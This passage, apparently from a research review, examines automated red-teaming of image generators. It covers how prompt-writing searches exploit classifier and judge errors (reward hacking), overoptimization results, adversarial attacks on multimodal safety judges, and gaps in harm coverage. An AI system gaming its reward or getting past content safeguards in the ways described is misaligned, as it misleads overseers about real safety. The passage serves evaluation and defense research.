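Rescoring shows that the successes were mostly false, but not that the reward caused this, since a weak prompt writer might have failed with any reward. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore trained the same three methods again with the calibrated judge as the reward. This comes closest to a causal test because they aimed to change only the reward in the training loop. The table shows the share of images that the calibrated judge counted as violations.

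| Method | Original reward | Calibrated judge as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| FGPI-style | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| RPG-RT | 0.3% | 1.7% |

All three improved. The FGPI-style results are the most informative because they can be compared with an untrained prompt writer, which scored 2.5%. Training with the original reward raised that score by only 0.4 percentage points, even though the classifier behind that reward counted 73% of prompts as successes. Training with the calibrated judge raised it by 5.8 points.

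The calibrated judge both guided the new searches and counted their successes, so this experiment has the same weakness it was meant to expose. Some of the gains may be the judge's mistakes. The FGPI-style method's gain would vanish completely if the judge's precision on the new images were about a third of its precision on the old ones (2.9 divided by 8.3). That is possible, but it would be a steep drop. Human labels on a sample from each run would settle the question.

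#### What a better reward could not fix

The gains disappeared when the researchers tightened the filter. The moderation service in their FLUX.2 test system blocks any image that scores above a chosen threshold. The results above used a permissive threshold of 0.85. At a threshold of 0.05, the Curiosity-driven and FGPI-style prompt writers both scored 0%, even though they had trained with the calibrated judge. Training them directly against the stricter filter also gave 0%.

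The likely reason is a shortage of examples. While collecting training data for the FGPI-style method, the researchers made 1,444 requests under the permissive filter and got 51 images that the judge counted as violations. Under the strict filter, they made 1,550 requests and got 3. An accurate reward can distinguish a violation from a near miss, but that helps little if the search rarely produces a violation.

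RPG-RT had a related problem. Its successful prompts mostly repeated or recombined parts of the human-written prompts it started from, and when it started from simpler prompts, it had no successes as scored by the calibrated judge. So these methods had faults besides the poor reward.

### How faithful the reruns were

These experiments all come from White Circle, whose own method looks better when older ones do badly. The researchers call their versions of the older methods best-effort reproductions. They had no usable code or training data for FGPI and could only approximate it, so the original may work even though their version failed.

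RPG-RT has public code, which Kharlapenko and colleagues reran on a downloadable generator with a built-in safety method. It succeeded 75% of the time, close to the 77% they give as the original result, which suggests that they ran the code properly.

The comparison is looser on DALL·E 3. Cao and colleagues generated 30 images for each of 10 prompts and reported a success rate of 31.33%, or 94 of 300 images, based on NudeNet's classifications. Those 10 prompts aren't public, so the rerun used 33 others from the released set. Cao and colleagues used Vicuna-7B to write prompts, while Kharlapenko and colleagues list a Qwen model. OpenAI may also have changed DALL·E 3's safeguards between the two tests.

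The rerun therefore can't show how many of the original 94 images were violations. A false positive rate of 1.5% would account for only 4 or 5 of them. The rest were either real violations or images of a kind that NudeNet misclassifies unusually often, and someone would have to look at them to find out which.

The calibrated judge also guided White Circle's own method, RISE, which could have learned to produce harmless images that the judge flags. For nudity, however, the RISE results count only images that people confirmed as violations. The older methods had no such filter when the judge rescored them, so its false positives would have inflated their results. The judge would be biased against the older methods only if it missed their violations in particular.

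### Which harmless images earn a reward

The false positives that researchers describe usually contain something that often accompanies harm but is harmless in context. In searches for nudity, NudeNet can flag clothed people and skin-like textures. In searches for violence, a red liquid can look like blood even when the objects around it suggest it is something else. Image generators can produce such pictures easily, and there is little reason for a product's safeguards to block them.

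Sometimes the classifier works correctly but measures the wrong thing. Cao and colleagues also tested RPG-RT on discrimination, using software that estimates the skin tone of faces. They labelled an image unsafe if the face had a darker tone, so an ordinary portrait of a dark-skinned person counted as a successful attack. On two protected versions of Stable Diffusion, RPG-RT succeeded 53.3% and 69.4% of the time by this measure, compared with 50.0% and 61.7% for *FLIRT*. We can learn very little about discrimination from these rates, even if the skin-tone classifier is perfectly accurate.

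A search can also raise its success rate by finding the same violation repeatedly, which can make it less useful even if every flagged image is a violation. RPG-RT's scoring model includes a term that separates an image's harmful content from the rest of the scene. When Cao and colleagues removed it, the success rate rose, but the images no longer resembled what the original prompts described. Giving less weight to similarity had much the same effect. They kept both the term and the weight on similarity because homogeneous images would leave many of the target's weaknesses unexplored.

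### The same problem in other systems

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured reward hacking in language models under controlled conditions. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 pairs of responses to predict which response the larger model would score higher. They then optimized a language model's responses against one of the smaller models and tracked the scores from both reward models.

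The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score, which represented the truth, rose at first and then fell. When the method was to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score, the true score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the selected responses have moved from the language model's original behavior. The constant α sets how fast the true score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh that improvement. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.2, for example, the true score peaks at a d of 2.5 and returns to its starting value at a d of 5. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 responses, and it also predicted the results with up to 60,000.

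Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but a penalty for straying from the original model only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Curiosity-driven red teaming uses this kind of penalty, so the penalty may not protect it from reward hacking. Gao and colleagues caution, however, that their finding about the penalty could depend on their settings.

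The pure-noise model from earlier can't explain a fall in the true score, because under that model more selection always raises the true score. Either the noise had a different distribution or the small reward models made systematic mistakes. The classifier's score keeps rising after the true score peaks, so a red team can't tell from the classifier's score alone when to stop.

RPG-RT's training method doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in the family of methods that includes DPO. The formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fit these results well. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of ground truth.

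#### How much more labels would help

More human labels allow more optimization, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, showed that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the optimization may use. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization can't add to the achievable improvement and may start to exploit errors. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.9 to 11.5, so a hundred times as many labels raises the ceiling by only about 29%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

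The proof assumes that all information about the true reward comes from the labeled comparisons. A vision-language judge has already been trained on many images before anyone labels one for calibration, so the exact numbers don't apply to it. The result is still a reason to doubt that collecting more labels of the same kind would be enough to make a reward safe for a very long search.

#### Training the image generator itself

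Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards that score images for quality rather than harm. They trained the generator Janus-Pro with rewards from a model of human preferences, an object detector, or a judge of whether the image matched the prompt. A fourth version combined the human-preference model with the object detector.

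The generator exploited every reward. Training with the human-preference model produced garish, oversaturated pictures, and training with the object detector produced simple scenes with the named objects in the middle. All four versions of the generator made images with duplicated limbs or merged objects that still received high scores. Combining two rewards made training more stable but only partly solved the problem, so the detector ensembles described earlier may also be only a partial fix.

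Hong, Kao and colleagues then tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, one with such defects and one without. Counting ties as half, the models preferred the clean image between 39% and 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An open vision-language model reached 80% after software refined its instructions using about 200 example images. Adding it to the other rewards made the generated images more realistic. A red team could try the same approach by collecting false positives from a trial search and penalizing images that resemble them.

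A red-teaming search probably has less room to exploit its reward than training the generator does. The search changes only the prompts, so it can reach only pictures the generator can already draw, while training can create new kinds of strange pictures. But any generator can draw walls of red paint and people in swimsuits, which are harmless and could still trigger the classifier.

### Whether better judges are exploited too

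A stronger judge makes fewer errors for a search to exploit, but the search can still concentrate on those that remain. For example, Kharlapenko and colleagues revised their criteria because their trial searches produced cases of reward hacking.

The most direct warning that a search may learn to trigger the classifier without causing harm comes from text red teaming. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, from four language models under five kinds of attack. By the paper's counts, people agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement. On a balanced subset, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance.

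Human ratings stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, so more optimization didn't produce more harm. One attack, best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

The study also includes a search that uses a judge's score as feedback. On one target model, a judge called JailJudge had an AUC of 0.48 on that search's responses, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.64 on responses from a similar search without the feedback. This difference is consistent with reward hacking, but it is only one comparison. Agreement among the judges did not guarantee accuracy, since nearly all of them were wrong on some requests.

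These results probably understate how accurate judges are on ordinary responses, since every response had already received a positive verdict from one judge, rightly or wrongly. The judges were also fairly small models. But a search that maximizes a judge's score selects its outputs in much the same way.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tested whether barely visible changes to unsafe images could alter a judge's safety score out of 100. With a short set of instructions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, gave the images an average score of 27.9 before the changes and 83.3 after. With the rule-by-rule method from Wang, Hu and colleagues, its average rose from 81.8 to 98.7. The average from PerspectiveVision, the specialized safety classifier from Qu and colleagues, rose from 26.5 to 60.7.

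The changes carried over poorly to GPT-5, a stronger model. In a separate test of image quality, altering pictures to fool the small Qwen model raised GPT-5's scores for them by less than one point on average.

This is only indirect evidence about red teaming. Wang, Pang and colleagues edited pixels, which a search over prompts cannot do. They also made unsafe images look safe, whereas reward hacking requires harmless images to look unsafe. However, ordinary blurring that wasn't meant to deceive still lowered the small model's safety score by 12.5 points under one set of instructions, and a search can produce similar differences in style by chance.

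The human review of RISE is the best evidence about a strong judge in an actual image search. RISE's second stage reuses only the approaches with the highest judge scores from the first. If those scores were high because of the judge's mistakes, people should confirm a smaller share of successes in the second stage than in the first. The table gives that share for nudity, calculated from the published success rates.

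| Target | Confirmed, first stage | Confirmed, second stage |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 44% | 55% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 56% | 60% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 66% | 65% |

The share rose on two targets and barely changed on the third. The judge made many mistakes, but the search didn't drift toward them.

The RISE result covers one harm and a fairly short search of about 4,000 images per target, and the reviewers came from the team that built the method. The researchers had already removed the exploits they noticed in trial runs. A longer search could turn out differently, as could a search for graphic violence, where the judge's precision was as low as 38%. Labeling a sample of flagged images from each stage of the search would show whether the share confirmed as harmful falls.

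## Which harms are searched for because a detector exists

Checking a sample of flagged images can expose false alarms, but not harms that no classifier was scoring. Qu and colleagues compared 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E with the documentation and training data of eight common classifiers to work out which harms each classifier should be able to detect. The table separates the five detectors from the three general vision-language models (GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP).

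| Harm | Detectors that cover it, of 5 | General models, of 3 | Total, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 4 (all except Q16) | 3 | 7 |
| Shocking, violence, hate, political | 2 (Q16, Multi-Headed Safety Classifier) | 3 | 5 |
| Harassment | 2 (Q16, LAION's detector) | 3 | 5 |
| Self-harm, illegal activity, deception, health | 1 (Q16) | 3 | 4 |
| Spam | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Qu and colleagues assumed that the general models cover all 11 categories. They assumed this of GPT-4V because the categories come from OpenAI, and of the two open models because GPT-4V had generated some of their training data. In the tests that followed, however, LLaVA hardly detected spam, with an F1 of 0.05.

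Q16's coverage is also weaker than it appears. It has one output, "morally negative", which Qu and colleagues mapped to nine categories by matching ideas such as harm, inequality and degradation to OpenAI's policy. A flag therefore doesn't show which of the nine triggered it. NudeNet and Q16 together nominally cover every category except spam, which helps explain why so many researchers consider the pair sufficient, but their combined F1 across those ten categories was 0.665.

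### What the main searches look for

| Search | Harms | What scores the images |
|---|---|---|
| Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues | "Not safe for work" images | One not-safe-for-work detector |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Nudity and anything Q16 calls negative | NudeNet and Q16 |
| *ART* | Hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking, illegal activity | Six detectors, any of which is enough |
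| *GenBreak* | Nudity, violence, hate | LlavaGuard and the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier, plus NudeNet for nudity |
| Ma and colleagues | All 11 categories, including spam and deception | Gemma 3, as a judge |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | Nudity, graphic violence, self-injury, hate, suicide | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a written criterion for each harm |

All six searches target sexual images, and only the one by Ma and colleagues targets deception, political content or spam. The searches that rely on detectors stay close to what those detectors were built for, and the only search that covers all 11 categories uses a judge. This doesn't prove that researchers choose harms because detectors exist, since nearly every product bans nudity, which is a good reason to test for it.

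*ART* covers seven categories of harm, but these categories describe the prompts, and a flag from any of its six image detectors counts as a success in any category. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Q16 flagged 203 images from hate prompts, 203 from harassment prompts and 206 from self-harm prompts. Stable Diffusion's own filter, which detects only sexual content, flagged 13 images from hate prompts. Among prompts that passed the text filters, the success rates for six of the seven categories were between 59% and 65%. Rates this similar suggest that the detectors were responding to something the images had in common, such as a grim mood, rather than to seven separate harms.

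Researchers who test defenses have the same difficulty. *DiSCO* (2026) describes a way of rewriting prompts to make image generators safer, and uses Q16 to measure the improvement in all seven categories of the I2P prompt set. Adding the method to one existing defense lowered Q16's flag rate for self-harm from 31.1% to 13.6%. Another of the categories is sexual content, which Qu and colleagues found Q16 doesn't cover. A lower Q16 score there could mean that the images contain less nudity, or the same amount in more cheerful surroundings.

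### One collection of prompts, three rankings

The expanded prompt set from Quaye and colleagues shows what can happen when detectors score harms they weren't built for. The detectors only measured the results and gave the prompt writers no feedback, so reward hacking can't explain the oddities.

The researchers started with 6,105 prompts from four rounds of Adversarial Nibbler. Removing duplicates left 3,748, with eight times as many sexual prompts as hateful ones. To balance the set, they kept 250 prompts from each of its four categories, chosen from as many participants as possible.

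Four language models then wrote variations of each of these 1,000 seed prompts, following seven strategies that the researchers had identified in participants' notes. For each seed and strategy, the models produced 20 candidates, and software kept the four that differed most. This would have given 28,000 prompts, but the models refused some requests, leaving 27,650. Five image generators produced one image for each prompt.

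For comparison, the researchers also had the models write prompts from the seeds alone and from the strategies alone. The table shows the share of images that each detector flagged.

| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human prompts | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Seeds only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| Strategies only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Seeds and strategies | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

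A researcher could declare any of three methods the best by choosing the detector. NudeNet ranks prompts written from strategies alone first and prompts written from both seeds and strategies last. The Stable Diffusion filter reverses those two positions, and Q16 ranks the human prompts first.

Quaye and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that strategies alone are narrowly effective for sexual content, while the combined method is more consistent. But the Stable Diffusion filter also detects sexual content, so it should have flagged far more than 1.5% of the images if the strategies had produced mostly sexual ones. At least half of those images triggered NudeNet but not the filter, so one of the two detectors must have been wrong about many of them, though we can't tell which from the rates.

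The row for human prompts also has an advantage because it covers pictures that Nibbler participants had already selected as harmful, while the other rows cover whatever the generators produced.

#### What NudeNet was measuring

The results by category are stranger still. They cover only the prompts written from both seeds and strategies.

| Category of the seed prompt | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
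|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 31.1% | 40.7% | 6.4% |
| Hate | 31.2% | 27.4% | 13.5% |
| Sexual | 35.6% | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| Violent | 25.5% | 37.6% | 20.5% |

NudeNet flagged only 4.5 percentage points more images in the sexual category than in the bias category, and the Stable Diffusion filter flagged slightly more for bias. If s is the share of images that really show nudity, the expected share of flagged images is

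$$\text{flagged}=\text{FPR}+(\text{recall}-\text{FPR})\,s$$

On images from Leonardo.ai, NudeNet flagged 55% of the violations and 8% of the harmless images. If those rates held here, about 49% of the bias images would have to show nudity for NudeNet to flag 31.1% of them. The same calculation gives 37% for the violent category and 59% for the sexual one.

NudeNet flagged half of the pictures from prompts about bias, but many of these flags were probably false alarms. NudeNet is known to misclassify clothed people as nude, and clothed people appear in every category.

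Some of the nudity was real, though. Quaye and colleagues describe a picture in the hate category where the generator drew an almost naked woman, and they count this sexualization as part of the harm. A nudity detector can catch a stereotype like this one, but only because of the exposed skin.

None of the three detectors in the table measures bias directly. Only Q16 might pick it up, and it flagged 6.4% of the bias images, about the same share as for sexual content, which it wasn't trained to recognize. So the apparent successes in the bias category come mostly from the other two detectors, which were built to detect sexual content.

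The strongest evidence for the combined method concerns the variety of the prompts. They mention 535 different places and nationalities, compared with 58 in the human set. Quaye and colleagues also calculate the Shannon entropy, which is higher when a collection has more names and uses them more evenly:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to name i. The entropy rose from 5.28 to 7.48, which is equivalent to going from 39 equally common names to 179. Part of the increase comes from having 28 times as many prompts and from instructions telling the models to vary the location. More varied prompts could well reveal stereotypes about more countries, but none of the three detectors would flag them.

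### Why a search never reaches an unscored harm

In an automated search, a missing detector also changes which prompts get written. Suppose an early batch of 1,000 images contains 20 nudes and 300 demeaning stereotypes, and NudeNet provides the reward. The nudes score high and the stereotypes score close to zero, so the prompt writer imitates the prompts that produced nudes and drops the rest. After a few rounds, the search may produce fewer stereotypes than it did in the early batch. The final report then lists nudity as the generator's weakness and omits stereotypes, which were 15 times as common in that batch.

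Rewarding variety doesn't solve this. A bonus for unusual prompts may by chance lead the prompt writer to a harm that has no detector, but the harm score doesn't reward it for writing more prompts of that kind, and the final count doesn't include them as successes.

#### "None found" and "not looked for"

A result of zero is informative only if the classifier could have returned something else. Suppose a share p of the images are violations, the classifier's recall is r, and it flags none of n randomly chosen images. The probability of this happening is (1 − rp)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the share of violations:

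$$p\approx\frac{3}{n\,r}$$

With 1,000 images and a recall of 70%, the limit on the violation rate is about 0.4%, so "none found" is a meaningful result. With a recall of 5%, the limit is 6%. As recall approaches zero, the formula no longer rules out that every image is a violation. Even a good limit applies only to the kinds of prompts that were tried, and a search for nudity includes few prompts of other kinds.

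Published tables can make an untested category look like one with no failures. When *GenBreak* tested three commercial services, it left the violence and hate cells blank for Stability AI because the service had no safety checks for those categories at the time, so there was nothing to get past. Its table also has no violence or hate results for SneakyPrompt, an older method designed for nudity.

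Averaging over only the tested categories makes a product look equally safe in every category. Developers could avoid this by listing every category in their policy, with either the classifier used and its measured recall or the words "not tested".

### Stereotypes that appear only across many images

If a generator draws a woman every time someone asks for a nurse, it is reproducing a stereotype, even though each picture is harmless on its own and no single image shows the pattern.

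Averaging scores from single images doesn't measure bias. Suppose a classifier scores every picture of a female nurse 1 and every picture of a male nurse 0. A balanced generator averages 0.5 and one that draws only women averages 1. But one that draws only men averages 0, the best possible safety score, although it is as unbalanced as the one that draws only women. The average rises with the share of women, whereas bias is lowest somewhere in the middle. Cao and colleagues had a similar problem when they treated any face with a darker skin tone as evidence of discrimination.

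A search can look for stereotypes if it scores a whole set of images at once. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, built such a score. For each prompt, a generator draws N images and a language model writes N more specific versions of the prompt, such as "a male nurse" and "a female nurse". CLIP then measures the similarity Sᵢⱼ between version i and image j. The score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\tfrac12\left(Q_\alpha\{\max_j S_{ij}\}+Q_\alpha\{\max_i S_{ij}\}\right)}{\text{mean of all }S_{ij}}$$

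The first term is a low percentile of the similarities between each version and its best-matching image, so it falls when some versions have no matching image. The second term swaps the roles of images and versions, so it falls when some images match none of the versions. A lower score means more bias.

A simple example has two versions and two images, with a similarity of 0.3 for a match and 0.2 for a mismatch, and uses the minimum as the low percentile. If one image shows a woman and the other a man, both terms are 0.3 and the mean is 0.25, so the score is 1.2. If both images show women, the best match for "a male nurse" is 0.2, which lowers the first term to 0.2 and the score to 1.0. The search would therefore select this prompt over one that produced a woman and a man.

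Cohen and colleagues tested the score on Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of people in different professions. The score's ranking of the professions correlated at 0.72 with how strongly one group dominates each profession in US labor statistics, compared with 0.68 for an earlier method that measures gender and race directly. This is encouraging, but the statistics describe real jobs and don't show whether people would find the pictures harmful.

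The score also counts harmless sameness. For nurses, one version of Stable Diffusion drew mostly grayscale pictures, and another generator often added face masks. A search could therefore lower the score by finding prompts that always produce the same background. The score also depends on which alternatives the language model lists, because one it omits can't be counted as missing. Finally, the score requires many images. At 15 per prompt, a budget of 4,000 images covers about 267 prompts, whereas three per prompt would cover 1,333.

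Some stereotypes can be seen in a single image, especially one that tells a story. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min et al., 2026) compared photos, storyboards and comics from six generators. For the proprietary models, an average of 25.9% of photos were biased, compared with about 35.5% of storyboards and 44.1% of comics. A comic has to show who does what to whom, which gives the generator more opportunities to follow a stereotype. A red team that tested only photos would miss much of this bias, even with a perfect classifier for it.

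### Fakes that depend on the facts

The same realistic picture of a collapsed bridge could be a film still, part of a training exercise or an attempt to start a panic. Whether it deceives anyone depends on whether the bridge collapsed, what the caption claims and who shares it.

A classifier can enforce a rule about what is visible, such as a ban on pictures of politicians. This may be why GPT-4V scored much higher on generated political images (an F1 of 0.91) than on deceptive ones (0.42) in Qu and colleagues' tests. But a ban on politicians also covers obvious satire, and it misses deceptive images that don't show a politician.

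Ma and colleagues' judge receives the prompt as well as the picture, which adds slightly more context, but neither establishes what really happened. Developers could give the judge a list of recent events or let it search the news. It would then be checking facts as well as images, and some of its errors would be about the news.

### Real people who did not consent

Nudity detectors don't distinguish sexualized images of real people from those of invented ones. Qu and colleagues mention the explicit AI-generated pictures of Taylor Swift that spread online in January 2024. NudeNet could probably have flagged many of them, but it would have given the same score to a similar image of an invented person.

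Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January, and X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people in this way. A detector that counts only exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks would miss most bikini pictures, while one that also counts bare bellies would catch them but would flag ordinary holiday photographs of people in swimwear too.

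The harm comes from the lack of consent, which isn't visible in the picture. A fashion model may have agreed to a revealing image, while a woman whose colleague uploaded her photograph did not.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by banning something a judge can detect. For example, a rule could prohibit any edit that makes a person in an uploaded photograph appear less dressed, whether or not the person agreed. A judge could check this by comparing the original with the result. The searches described so far vary only the prompt and score only the output, so this check requires a different kind of search. The test photographs also need to show invented people or people who have agreed to the test, since using strangers' photographs would repeat the harm.

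### Images that testers may not make

For child sexual abuse material, the obstacle is legal. In the UK, it is an offense to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, and generating such an image can count as making one. Anyone running an automated search that rewarded these images would therefore commit the offense each time it succeeded. Researchers can't collect a labeled test set either, so they can't measure a classifier's recall in the usual way.

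An ethics board approved the study by Qu and colleagues on the condition that annotators saw nothing illegal to view, and the team states that its dataset contains no such material. This was clearly the right decision, but it means the benchmark's 11 categories of harm leave out illegal material that is among the worst.

In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. Authorized testing could provide results where no one had looked for this harm before. Academic groups and small companies without authorization would still have to rely on indirect evidence.

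Stable Diffusion's filter is stricter with pictures that resemble children, which shows that some protection is possible without using illegal images. But without a lawful way to test the filter, outsiders can't tell how many violations it misses.

### How far written criteria can fill the gaps

However, a judge doesn't need a detector for each harm. Kharlapenko and colleagues designed their search to work with any criterion that people can write down and calibrate. People supply only the criterion and three to five one-sentence scenarios.

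The results show that this also works for harms other than nudity. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded. People confirmed the figures for nudity, while those for the other harms are mostly estimated from the judge's precision.

| Harm | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
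| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

On GPT-Image-2, all four other harms had higher success rates than nudity, and the rate for hate was about nine times as high. A team that searched only for nudity would have rated GPT-Image-2 the safest of the three products, although its estimated rate for graphic violence was more than three times that of DALL·E 3. Developers may protect best against the harms they can measure best, in which case a search for nudity tests a product where its protection is strongest.

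The comparison is rough because the searches had different budgets and two of the DALL·E 3 results come from a different prompt writer. Some of the precision estimates also depend on one person's labels.

Kharlapenko and colleagues still had good reasons to make nudity their main comparison. All the products prohibit it, eliciting it is difficult enough to separate good methods from bad ones, and their annotators agreed about it more than about any other harm. On DALL·E 3, the judge was also more precise about nudity than about any of the other four harms.

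Red teams that compare methods on nudity get the most reliable numbers but learn little about other failures. Searching more widely reveals more of the product's weaknesses, but red teams can't measure them as well. The gap between Ma and colleagues' judge and their human annotators shows the risk of searching more widely without calibration.

A written criterion also works only if the judge receives the information required to apply it. "A realistic image of a public event that did not happen" is a clear definition, but a judge given only the image can't apply it. The judge needs a set of images to assess stereotypes, the original to assess an edited photograph, and the relevant facts to identify a fake.
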